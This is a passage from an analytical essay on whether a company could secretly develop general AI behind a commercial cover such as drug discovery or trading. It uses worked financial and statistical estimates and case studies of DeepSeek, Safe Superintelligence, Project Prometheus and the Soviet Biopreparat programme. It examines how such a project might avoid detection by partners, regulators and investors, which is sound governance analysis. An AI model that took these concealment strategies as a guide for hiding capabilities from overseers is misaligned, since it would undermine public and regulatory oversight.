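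### How a small drug company gets paid

Small drug companies rarely sell medicines themselves. They license them to a large company, which runs the later trials and pays in stages. In March 2026 Insilico licensed a group of drugs not yet tested in people to Eli Lilly, and agreed to look for more against targets Lilly would choose. The deal's headline value was $2.75 billion.

Lilly pays only $115 million of the total upfront. Insilico Medicine describes the rest as development, regulatory and commercial milestone payments. The first fall due when a drug reaches an agreed stage of testing, the second generally depend on approval, and the third depend on sales. If a drug reaches the market, Insilico also receives royalties, a percentage of sales that rises as sales grow. If every drug fails early, Lilly owes almost nothing more.

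So the initial payment is about 4 percent of the headline figure. The share is lower at Isomorphic. As of February 2026, Dubach (2026) counts more than $4 billion in headline value across its drug deals, of which $82.5 million, or about 2 percent, is upfront cash.

The other $2.635 billion of the Lilly deal is worth much less than it sounds. Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, puts the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval at 8 percent. Suppose, crudely, that every later payment depended on approval. The expected value would be

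0.08 × $2,635 million ≈ $211 million,

spread over a decade or so. Some milestones come earlier and are likelier to be paid, but these drugs had not even reached trials, so the estimate is not obviously too low. An AI that doubled the chance of approval would add another $211 million. That is a lot of money for a company the size of Insilico, and about 2 percent of the low end of the essay's main estimate.

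### Following twenty candidates

To see when the money would arrive, suppose two companies each start designing 20 drug candidates in 2027. One is an ordinary firm whose candidates have the 8 percent approval rate. The other has a hidden general AI that doubles the rate to 16 percent, which is more than the 12 percent Narasimhan hopes AI will bring within a decade.

Somebody has to decide where in the trials the AI makes the difference. Phase I mostly tests safety, and Phase II tests whether the drug treats the disease. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 70 percent of the drugs that reach Phase II go no further. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its biological target to a lock. Most failed drugs fit their lock well enough, but it was the wrong lock. A general AI that had read the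 medical literature might choose better locks, so in this example it doubles the Phase II success rate from 30 to 60 percent and changes nothing else. With half the candidates passing Phase I and 53 percent of those that reach Phase III winning approval, the ordinary firm's overall rate is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.53 ≈ 0.08.

The remaining figures are assumptions. Each candidate costs $30 million to design and test in animals. Both companies license all 20 candidates when human trials begin, and the partner pays for the trials. For each candidate, the partner also pays $20 million on licensing, $20 million at the start of Phase II, $50 million at the start of Phase III and $200 million on approval, then royalties of $100 million a year. The first payment is 7 percent of the possible total before royalties, which is more generous than the terms Insilico and Isomorphic got.

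| Year | Event | Ordinary firm: candidates | Ordinary firm: money | Hidden AI: candidates | Hidden AI: money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–29 | Design and animal tests | 20 | –$600m | 20 | –$600m |
| 2030 | Phase I begins | 20 | $400m | 20 | $400m |
| 2031 | Phase II begins | 10 | $200m | 10 | $200m |
| 2033 | Phase III begins | 3 | $150m | 6 | $300m |
| 2037 | Approval | 1.6 | $320m | 3.2 | $640m |
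| Each later year | Royalties | 1.6 | $160m | 3.2 | $320m |

(The fractions are averages over many such companies.)

The two companies earn the same amount until 2033, even though the hidden AI has been choosing drug targets since 2027. By the time of approval, the AI has earned its company an extra $470 million over ten years, and it earns an extra $160 million a year after that. This would not be enough to pay for a frontier model in 2027, and the money would arrive too late to be used for one.

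The company could keep the drugs and run the trials itself. It would then receive the full price of each medicine instead of a royalty, but it would also have to pay for the failures. Suppose each candidate costs $20 million in Phase I, $70 million in Phase II and $500 million in Phase III. The ordinary firm spends $3.2 billion, or $2 billion per approved drug, which is close to the industry figure in *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*. The company with the hidden AI spends $4.7 billion, because twice as many of its candidates reach Phase III. It gets more for each dollar but needs another $1.5 billion before its first sale.

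A higher base rate of approval helps somewhat. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* puts the failure rate at 86 percent, which would leave the ordinary firm with 2.8 approvals and the other firm with 5.6. But the dates, which are the main difficulty, stay the same.

The AI can certainly speed up drug design, but it can shorten human trials only so far. Insilico says it takes 12 to 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for the final animal tests, against an industry average of four and a half years. *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually save five years of discovery, but she also says that nobody can skip human safety trials. An AI could recruit patients faster and pick doses better, but it could not shorten a three-year follow-up, however good the molecules were. Narasimhan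 hopes AI might cut development from about twelve years to eight.

The other possible source of money is investors. Isomorphic raised $7.7 billion, not far below the essay's $10 billion, before running any human trials. A secret project could in principle run on that much money for years. But the people running it would have to either spend the money on something other than what they told investors it was for, or let the investors in on the secret. Investors who put in this much also ask where the money goes. So drug discovery probably fails condition 4, that the business earns enough to pay for the project. It might meet a weaker condition, that the business attracts enough investment, while enthusiasm for AI medicines lasts.

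### When the results would start to look odd

The slow trials do help with concealment. In the example, the company with the hidden AI gets six of its ten candidates through Phase II, where an ordinary firm would expect three. An ordinary firm has about a 4.7 percent chance of getting at least six through by luck, so if a hundred such firms each had ten drugs in Phase II, about five would do it.

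Outsiders would learn even less from approvals. An ordinary firm with 20 candidates has a 21 percent chance of three or more approvals, and the company with the hidden AI would expect 3.2 from the same number. A rival looking at the record in 2037, after a decade of work, would have no good reason to suspect anything. Luck would become a poor explanation only after about a hundred candidates, when the company would expect 16 approvals instead of 8. An ordinary firm would do that well less than 1 percent of the time.

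Openly built AI may already be doing this well. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues studied the early trials of AI-discovered drugs. According to Dubach's summary of their results, 80 to 90 percent passed Phase I, against a historical average of 40 to 65 percent, and about 40 percent passed Phase II, much like other drugs. If those rates last and Phase III goes as in the example, between 17 and 19 percent of AI-discovered drugs would win approval, slightly more than with the hidden AI. The early results may well not last, since few AI-designed drugs have finished their trials and no regulator had approved one by February 2026. But if they do, the secret AI would do no better than programs its competitors buy or build.

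A partner would probably notice something before a regulator did. Regulators judge a medicine by its trial data and have little reason to ask who thought of the molecule. Lilly picks some of the targets in its deal with Insilico, and its own chemists know how hard those targets are. If a partner hands over ten proteins that its chemists have struggled with for years and gets back ten good molecules in a month, it doesn't need to wait for a trial to suspect something. It now takes much more to arouse suspicion than it once did, though. Insilico says publicly that it makes only 60 to 200 molecules to find each candidate, whereas conventional teams often start by screening hundreds of thousands of existing compounds.

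Rivals would look at which proteins the company chose as drug targets. Bruce Booth, an investor at Atlas Venture, counts more than a hundred drug programmes against each of the eight most popular targets worldwide. A small company that kept choosing targets nobody else had tried, and kept being right, would stand out. Its patents would show everyone which molecules it had made.

A listed company would attract notice sooner, because analysts can make money by explaining its success. Insilico's shares rose by as much as 15 percent when it announced the Lilly deal, according to Bloomberg's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026).

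In this example, the company has a fairly good chance of staying unnoticed, mainly because its AI achieves so little. To pay for itself through medicines, an AI would need to produce far more than 3.2 approvals, and that many would stand out statistically.

### What the owners give up

The company could instead sell its AI. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Neither figure is confirmed, and OpenAI's is a large jump from the more than $40 billion reported in August. But OpenAI's finance chief had earlier put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, which is still very large.

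Insilico's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $213 million a year. If the Reuters figure is right, Anthropic takes in that much in less than 30 hours. The hidden AI's drugs would bring in $320 million a year from 2037, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue at the same rate.

The comparison makes selling the model openly look more lucrative than it would be for a drug company in some ways. Annualised revenue scales up a recent month or so to a full year, and it doesn't subtract the enormous sums AI companies spend on computing. Those companies also have sales staff, famous products and data centres that a drug company lacks, so a drug company with an equally good model couldn't serve nearly as many customers. But even one percent of Anthropic's reported revenue is $650 million a year, twice the royalties in the example, and that money could start arriving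 within months.

Owners who keep the AI confined to chemistry give up this money, and the loss grows with time. Suppose the company is two years ahead in 2027. It could spend those two years selling something nobody else has. By 2029 rivals sell the same thing, and the price falls. Under the drug plan, the first extra income arrives in 2033, when rivals have had an equally good AI for four years and have probably been designing drugs with it. Sally Epstein, an entrepreneur in residence at the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, says the leading AI companies all moved into biology in 2026: Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for $400 million in April, and OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for molecular biology.

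Secrecy also hurts investors and staff. Outside shareholders own part of a company that may have the most valuable technology there is, but its shares are priced as if it were just a decent biotech firm. If the company needs more money, it has to sell new shares at that price. The researchers know what their friends at AI companies earn, and they can't tell a new employer what they have achieved. Both groups have a reason to argue for revealing the AI, and their case gets stronger as rivals catch up.

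Patents are the best financial argument for secrecy. A lead in AI may last a year or two, but a patent lasts twenty years from filing. A company that used a brief lead to find and patent the best molecules for fifty diseases would still hold those patents after everyone else had caught up. It could do this while selling the AI too, but its customers would then use the AI to find the same molecules first, so secrecy might be worth something. But Epstein argues that finding molecules was never the bottleneck in drug development. If so, most of the work would remain after the company had its patents, because somebody would still have to run expensive trials.

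### Why they might do it anyway

These incentives wouldn't move founders who don't care much about money. Someone who controls the votes and believes that a released general AI could kill people will not release it for $65 billion or any other amount. Such founders exist. For them, the incentive argument shows only that they need control of the company and funding that doesn't have to produce a return soon, and that they couldn't easily delegate, because a successor who cared slightly more about money could make a great deal of it by releasing the AI.

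Fear of theft can also discourage a company from selling access to its model. The company wouldn't have to hand over the model itself, but it would have to run it on many more machines and let more staff reach it, and rivals could train their own systems on its answers. An owner who expects a hostile government to steal the model might think the sales aren't worth the risk.

As a compromise, the company could sell the public models slightly weaker than its best system and use the income to pay for the best one. This would probably solve the money problem, but it would also make the company an AI company, which people watch closely for signs of general AI. The company would then no longer have much use for a drug business.

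The owners could also choose a different cover. A drug takes ten years to test, but other businesses bring in money within days.

### Trading instead of medicines

gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes a short social-media post from March 2026 by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick argues that financial markets are, "almost by definition", the easiest place to make money quickly from a superhuman AI, so the first lab to build one would keep it quiet for as long as it could. "Beats charging for API access", he adds, referring to the fees programmers pay to use a model.

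Finance has some advantages over drug discovery. A trade can pay off the same day, and the company doesn't need patients, partners or a regulator's approval for each idea. Trading firms already hire mathematicians, buy fast computers and refuse to discuss what they do with them. The hedge fund High-Flyer has also used trading profits to fund serious AI research at DeepSeek. Tegmark's fictional team decided against the stock market, but it could make money from films instead.

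Mollick writes about a *superhuman* AI, which is a higher standard than general AI. A system only as good as a skilled trader would compete with thousands of skilled traders and the programs they use, so it would not succeed "almost by definition." It might still do well, since a company can run many copies of it around the clock.

Even a superhuman trader has to find somebody to trade with, and its own orders move prices against it. Traders often estimate this with a square-root rule. If a stock's price typically moves by σ in a day, and a buyer takes a fraction *f* of the day's trading, the buyer pushes the price up by roughly σ√*f*. Suppose the AI knows that a stock will rise by 1 percent, σ is 2 percent, and $1 billion of the stock changes hands each day. Treating the whole push as a cost, the profit is

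*f* × $1 billion × (0.01 − 0.02√*f*).

If the AI buys 1 percent of the day's volume, it makes $80,000. Its profit peaks at about $370,000, when it buys one-ninth of the volume, or about $111 million of stock. If it buys a quarter, the price rises by the full 1 percent while it is still buying, and it makes nothing. Better predictions raise these figures, but the AI's own buying still limits its profit.

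At the best trade size, each dollar of purchases earns a third of a cent. To make $10 billion a year over 250 trading days, the AI would have to buy $12 billion of stock every day. To match Anthropic's reported revenue, it would have to buy $78 billion a day and have a 1 percent edge on every stock it bought. Those stocks would need about $700 billion of daily trading between them, which is probably a large part of everything that trades on American exchanges. The AI could also trade bonds and currencies, whose markets are bigger, or make slower bets that it builds up over weeks. So it looks possible for a superhuman trader to make a few billion dollars a year, and perhaps more. But the claim that this "beats charging for API access" was stronger when API access earned less.

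Noahpinion, an economics blog, asks whether AI trading will uncover hidden information, which makes markets better at allocating capital, or only start a pointless arms race. The difference also matters for the secret, because it affects who loses the money. An AI could profit from knowledge, for example by working out before anyone else that a factory is failing. If it instead profits by outguessing other traders, it takes money from firms that employ clever people to find out why they are losing. Those firms would change their methods, and the AI's profits would shrink.

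Brokers and exchanges keep records of trades, and regulators look for people who repeatedly buy just before good news, since that pattern suggests insider trading. A superhuman forecaster's trades would show the same pattern. An investigation wouldn't necessarily reveal the AI, but it would bring in outsiders with the right to ask questions. Otherwise, a trading firm is better cover than a drug company, because some funds beat the market for years and nobody can be sure whether the cause is skill, luck or a machine. The gentic.news article suggests that the first sign of a general AI might be a fund with unusually good results, but concedes that this would be ambiguous and easy to deny.

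But a trading AI needs knowledge of the world. Noahpinion describes using a language model to judge how excited people are about a stock, then buying before they do. Trading well on that requires understanding crowds, rumours and fear, as well as elections, central banks and the habits of chief executives. Chemists can test a drug-discovery AI's molecules in cells, but a trading AI's orders take effect within milliseconds, and a person who stopped to check each one would lose most of the profit.

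## DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence: labs that did not live on selling AI

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, has already paid for general AI research with money from trading. Two American companies, Safe Superintelligence and Project Prometheus, raised billions from investors before they had anything to sell. All three started without much income from selling AI, as the drug-discovery company would have to, though none of them hid behind a cover business. They differed greatly in how much information they disclosed.

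### A hedge fund's computers

Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer with two university classmates after they had begun trading during the global financial crisis, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The fund's programs look for patterns in market data and trade on them, so it had an ordinary reason to buy computers. Its first cluster, Fire-Flyer I, cost about 200 million yuan and had about 1,100 graphics chips, which can also be used to train AI models. In 2021 the fund began building Fire-Flyer II, with a budget of 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. A technical paper that its engineers published in 2024 describes a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 3,200 H100s. High-Flyer had bought a large stock of A100s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2022.

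Trading would have been a good cover story for all this, and some people apparently suspected High-Flyer of having one. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that many people imagined some unknown business reason for the chips, but that the main motive was curiosity. He didn't need a cover by then, because High-Flyer had announced in April 2023 that it would set up a lab to work on general AI. The lab became a separate company, DeepSeek, that July.

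From the start, DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and described its methods in papers. In November 2023 it released a model for writing code and then a general language model with 67 billion parameters. It released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and charged so little for it that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices. V3 followed on 26 December 2024, and R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025.

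The V3 paper lists about 200 people. It says that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million. The paper also says that this figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research or failed experiments, but many people who repeated the figure left that out.

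The hedge fund's older chips could probably have done the job too. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At a third of its theoretical speed, Fire-Flyer II can do about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it could have done the arithmetic for training V3 in a little over five weeks. This estimate does not account for the A100s' smaller memory or for the fact that the engineers designed V3 around newer chips. Still, a trading firm owned, for reasons nobody needed to question, roughly enough computing power to train one of the best models of 2024. V3 was well short of general AI, but High-Flyer came closer than any drug company has to meeting the conditions about equipment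 and income.

It is much less clear that trading could pay for a frontier model now. Suppose a fund manages $8 billion, about the size that press reports gave for High-Flyer in early 2025. If it charges 1 percent of that a year plus a fifth of its profits, and earns 15 percent, it takes in

$80 million + 0.2 × $1.2 billion = $320 million

before it pays anyone. That buys a Fire-Flyer II every six months. But DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in June 2026, its first money from outside investors, as Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports, and the imaginary fund would need 23 years to earn that. The example may be too pessimistic, since Liang put about $3 billion of his own into the round, which is hard to square with fees this low. He still chose to ask for the rest.

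By late November 2026, DeepSeek had raised roughly 100 billion yuan (nearly $15 billion) in its latest fundraising, at an implied valuation of $86 billion. Liang's stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 percent, which suggests that this money is on top of what DeepSeek raised in June. If so, DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in 2026. That is within the $10 billion to $100 billion range used as the main case in the essay on secret intelligence explosions.

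Liang got this money on terms that would suit a secretive founder. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that most investors in the June round had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was a state-backed fund, which kept its votes. Liang had told investors that basic research would come before short-term profit, but according to Mint, some still pressed him to find more ways to charge users. He also got these terms only after his models had made him famous, and a founder hiding an AI could not become famous that way.

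### Who had noticed, and who had not

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value as investors worried that good models might need fewer expensive chips. The V3 paper, with its figure of $5.576 million, had already been public for a month.

Many specialists had already been paying attention to DeepSeek. By May 2024, its Chinese competitors were cutting prices to match it. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote about V2 that same month. In November, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview with Liang. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised V3 on the day it appeared and remarked on how little it had cost to train. Most investors outside the field seem to have missed this until DeepSeek's app reached the top of the American download charts.

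DeepSeek hid almost nothing, yet nearly nine months passed between its first widely discussed model and the market's reaction. A lab needs less secrecy when people aren't paying attention to it, and people had reasons to overlook DeepSeek. It belonged to a hedge fund and had a small staff, and many Americans assumed that export controls had left Chinese labs further behind than they were. A drug company secretly building general AI would benefit from similar assumptions.

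But a secret project can't rely on this inattention, since the people who weren't looking mostly had no need to. The specialists noticed because DeepSeek gave them papers to read and models to test. If it had published nothing, they would have had to guess from Liang's interviews, the job advertisements and the known size of the cluster. They might have guessed that he was trying to build general AI, but they could hardly have known how well it was going. DeepSeek never tried to conceal V3, so its history doesn't show whether a lab could hide a success like that.

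DeepSeek may have concealed how many chips it has. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. He gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but it counted several types of chip from the same generation, including some that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. By that estimate, DeepSeek could have obtained and used most of its chips without breaking any rule. DeepSeek has documented the 10,000 A100s it shared with High-Flyer and the 2,048 H800s it used for V3, and no outsider has proved a larger total. If the higher figure is right, the company kept about three-quarters of its chips secret while much of the industry was studying it.

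DeepSeek hid neither its existence nor its success. Outsiders know least about the third secret, how its AI is used, because they can't tell whether High-Flyer trades with the help of a DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek has become steadily more visible. In April 2026 it released V4, which runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The Decoder calls V4 the largest open-weights model up to then. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek may go public in 2027. That would require it to disclose far more about its finances.

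### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), by contrast, announced its aim on its first day and has said very little since. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. The founders wrote on its website that superintelligence was the company's "entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). Superintelligence would outperform experts at nearly everything, so SSI is aiming beyond general AI.

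In *Superintelligence is within reach*, Safe Superintelligence's founders explain why they would have no other product. They write that a single focus spares them "management overhead or product cycles", and that their business model insulates safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They want to improve the system as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of capability. This is mostly an argument about distraction, since a company that must please customers every quarter will spend researchers' time on doing so. The statement doesn't argue for keeping the research's progress from outsiders, and the company's silence about it goes well beyond what avoiding distraction requires.

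Investors didn't mind. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024, according to its *Updates* (2025). A few months later it was raising about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its September valuation, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. SSI then had about 20 employees. It discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals. Sutskever had told associates only that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's. In April 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that two of the world's largest companies had also invested.

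Gross left that summer and joined Meta. In July, Sutskever sent staff and investors a message, which Safe Superintelligence (SSI) published. He mentioned rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI, but said it meant to finish its work itself and already had the people and computing power it needed.

SSI had promised a "straight shot" at superintelligence, with nothing for sale on the way. Sutskever softened that position a little that November in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on LessWrong, SSI was considering a product, partly because superintelligence might take a long time.

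Sutskever's other reason applies directly to the drug-discovery plan. He expects a superintelligence to be a system that is very good at learning, which would go out and learn from doing various jobs, rather than one that leaves the lab already knowing everything. If he is right, a developer who limits such a system to chemistry would keep it from learning most of what it could. Sutskever is about as committed to working in private as anyone in the industry, yet he still thinks the AI will have to work outside the lab.

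The largest investment came in July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing a "substantial" sum in SSI and that its newest chips would let SSI increase its computing tenfold. Nvidia didn't give the amount, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until then. Sutskever's public description of the research was still a single phrase about "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

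Press reports disagree about how much Safe Superintelligence has raised. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a figure of more than $7 billion, with a valuation of $32 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion, which matches the total of the three reported sums of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion. By August 2026 the company had just over 50 employees, so investors had put in roughly $150 million per employee.

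SSI has therefore never hidden its existence, but it has said little about its progress for more than two years. It had released no notable model or paper by the time of the Nvidia deal. Nvidia saw some of the research before it invested and said that SSI had reached significant milestones, but Nvidia now owns part of SSI and sells it chips, so it could be expected to praise the company. The deal is slightly better evidence than the praise. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", and a lab that multiplies its computing by ten presumably believes it has found something, though it could be wrong.

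In August, SSI's secrecy seemed about to end. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress, and that one of them, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, had said SSI would launch its first model within days. Unnamed experts told Globes that the model could update its own weights while it reads, which current models can't do. The article also cites a post by a Toronto researcher who said he had tried a remarkable model from an anonymous company. No launch seems to have followed, and none of these claims has been confirmed.

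A successful secret lab would probably look like this from the outside, but so would an unsuccessful one. Nobody without access can distinguish a company that has solved continual learning from one that has spent two years on an idea that doesn't work. The LessWrong commentary jokes that investors can't judge a lab on its revenue if it has none. Having no revenue protects a hidden breakthrough as well as a hidden failure, and it makes rumours like August's nearly worthless as evidence of either.

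### Project Prometheus

Jeff Bezos's company Project Prometheus tried to keep more secrets than SSI, at least at first, but its secrets came out much sooner. It shares its name with the AI in Tegmark's story but was less able to avoid press coverage.

The New York Times revealed Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus in November 2025. The company started with $6.2 billion, and Bezos would run it with Vik Bajaj, a chemist and physicist who used to work at Google X. By December it had more than 120 employees, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It must have been hiring for some time before the article appeared, so it did keep its existence quiet, probably for months.

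After that, details kept coming out. HotNews.ro's *Compania numită de Jeff Bezos după titanul care a furat focul*, relaying the Financial Times early in 2026, reported what Prometheus was building, where its offices were, that it was recruiting engineers near New Delhi to make precise 3D models of machine parts, and that there were talks with sovereign wealth funds. In April Newsbeast's *Τζεφ Μπέζος*, again relaying the Financial Times, reported that Prometheus was about to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $38 billion, and that it had hired Kyle Kosic, who had led the construction of a giant supercomputer for Elon Musk's xAI.

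Prometheus officially ended its secrecy on 11 June 2026. Bezos told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that it had raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation. The April leak was within about 7 percent of that valuation but less accurate about staff, since it mentioned hundreds of employees and Hoffman counts about 150.

Much of this came from people who knew about the fundraising, which was far too big to involve only a few people. A company that wants to raise $12 billion has to describe itself to banks and funds, including the ones that decide not to invest. SSI raised a comparable amount without leaking any important secrets, but it had already announced its existence and aim, so reporters who found its investors learned mostly about its valuation.

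Prometheus has been better at hiding what its AI can do. Bezos says the company is building an "artificial general engineer" that could let ten engineers do in a year what now takes a hundred engineers ten years. He and Bajaj have trained it partly on test results from manufacturers they won't name, and they have given few specifics about how well it works.

They also wouldn't discuss their plans for using it, which resemble the Omega Team's later businesses. According to the earlier reports, they want a separate holding company, with tens of billions of dollars, to buy industrial firms that their AI could improve. Newsbeast adds that Prometheus would train its systems on data from those firms. The owners could then profit from the AI by making better engines or buildings, without selling access to it. But newspapers reported the plan before the company had introduced itself. Success is therefore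 the only one of the three secrets that Prometheus has kept for any length of time, and it may not have much success to hide yet.

### Whether a reputation could stand in for an aim

SSI's investors accepted not knowing how Sutskever meant to build superintelligence, and JNS reports that he himself was the main reason they invested. SSI is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI labs that together raised $23 billion within two years, though fewer than 35 percent had put anything on sale. Investors are evidently willing to fund researchers with good reputations and wait for a product.

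They do know what they are waiting for, however. Suppose that a company which succeeded in building superintelligence would be worth $5 trillion. An investor could then justify SSI's $32 billion valuation with a chance of success of only

$32 billion / $5 trillion = 0.64 percent.

If the same investor thinks the company designs medicines, and that a great success would make it worth $200 billion, the chance of that success has to be 16 percent. A famous founder can persuade people to accept a small chance of an enormous reward, but only if he tells them what the reward is.

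Isomorphic is a partial counterexample. Investors gave it billions before it had tested a drug in people, and Hassabis's reputation surely helped. So a founder with a similar reputation could probably raise enough for a serious AI project by promising medicines. But if an investor wanted to look inside the company before investing, as Nvidia did at SSI, the founder could lose the largest investment by keeping the secret.

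A company that hides its real aim would find it harder to attract researchers. SSI's website offers them a chance to do their life's work on superintelligence, and an advertisement for a chemistry job would not attract the same people. A respected founder could approach researchers privately and explain the aim once they seemed trustworthy. This might work for a group the size of SSI's, although everyone who declined would have learned something about the project.

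His fame would also make secrecy harder. Reporters noticed when Kosic joined Prometheus, and they would notice if several leading language-model researchers joined a company that made cancer drugs. Liang, by contrast, told interviewers he preferred recent graduates, most of them from Chinese universities, to people with long experience. Outsiders have little reason to follow the career of a 24-year-old who joins a hedge fund.

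For this reason, Liang in about 2022 was probably better placed to hide his aim than any other founder, including Sutskever and Bezos. He had an income, control of the company, thousands of suitable chips and a business that gave him an ordinary reason to own them, and few people outside Chinese finance knew his name. He lacked only a wish to keep the project secret. A founder who tried this in 2026 would need far more money, or a much cheaper method than DeepSeek has found.

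## Biopreparat and the Glomar Explorer: secret programmes behind commercial covers

Liang never hid his AI lab behind his hedge fund, and nobody has yet caught a company building a frontier model behind another business. But governments have run large secret projects behind commercial covers, and the Soviet government used the production of medicines as a cover for one of them.

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or make biological weapons. The convention took effect in March 1975 (University of Maryland, 2013). Between those dates the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially existed to modernise Soviet biology and make medicines but mainly developed germs as weapons.

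### A pharmaceutical agency with a military budget

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the arrangement to two government orders. A top-secret order in 1971 called for the creation of Biopreparat and for military use of the new genetic engineering. A second order, in 1974, launched a programme to use biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. An institute that bought fermenters and hired microbiologists could therefore point to a real civilian policy that called for both.

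Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ. In *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at the peak, plus about 15,000 people in separate Ministry of Defence laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command from 1988 to 1992, told the United States Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 people at 40 facilities. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), he puts the whole weapons programme at more than 60,000 people. The two men therefore roughly agree on the total but divide it differently. Davis also includes workshops, garages and sites that existed only as cover.

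Davis thinks Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. That is 100 million roubles a year. Split among 50,000 employees, it comes to 2,000 roubles each per year, about what an average Soviet worker earned. This would leave nothing for buildings and equipment, so either Biopreparat had far fewer staff for most of that time or the true cost was much higher.

Sources disagree more about how much of the civilian work was real. Davis says it never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes a staff split about evenly between weapons and work on cures and antidotes, and says that by the 1980s the organisation handled most of the country's biotechnological production. Some of the work on antidotes may have served the weapons programme, which would explain part of the gap. But even at 15 percent,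 Biopreparat made medicines on a large scale, since 15 percent of 50,000 people is 7,500, about twenty times the staff of Isomorphic Labs.

The drug-discovery company would need its medicines, or investors who believe in them, to pay for its AI. The Soviet military budget paid for the whole programme, including the civilian research. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who persuaded the leadership to start the programme, reportedly said that the Central Committee would give no money if offered ten drugs, but would give full support if offered one weapon. Zilinskas can't confirm the quotation, but several former weapons scientists told him and his co-author that Ovchinnikov cared little about the weapons, and wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured.

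### Who inside knew what

Biopreparat limited what each employee knew much more strictly than a company could. The weapons work had its own security clearance, which few officials held in the early years. Even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the secrecy at Biopreparat from near the top. Alibek was an army colonel but never wore his uniform. He carried two versions of his identity card, one for a civilian employee and one showing his rank. In 1988 he met three missile officers who knew little about microbes. They didn't tell him which cities they had chosen as targets, and he didn't ask. He never told his driver what the meetings were about, though he supposed the driver had drawn his own conclusions.

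Staff still talked across these divisions. Alibek writes that he learned more from chatting during breaks than from a month of memos, and Zilinskas found that civilian scientists had learned much of what they knew from casual conversation with military colleagues. Secrets spread inside the programme for years without any foreign government learning them in detail.

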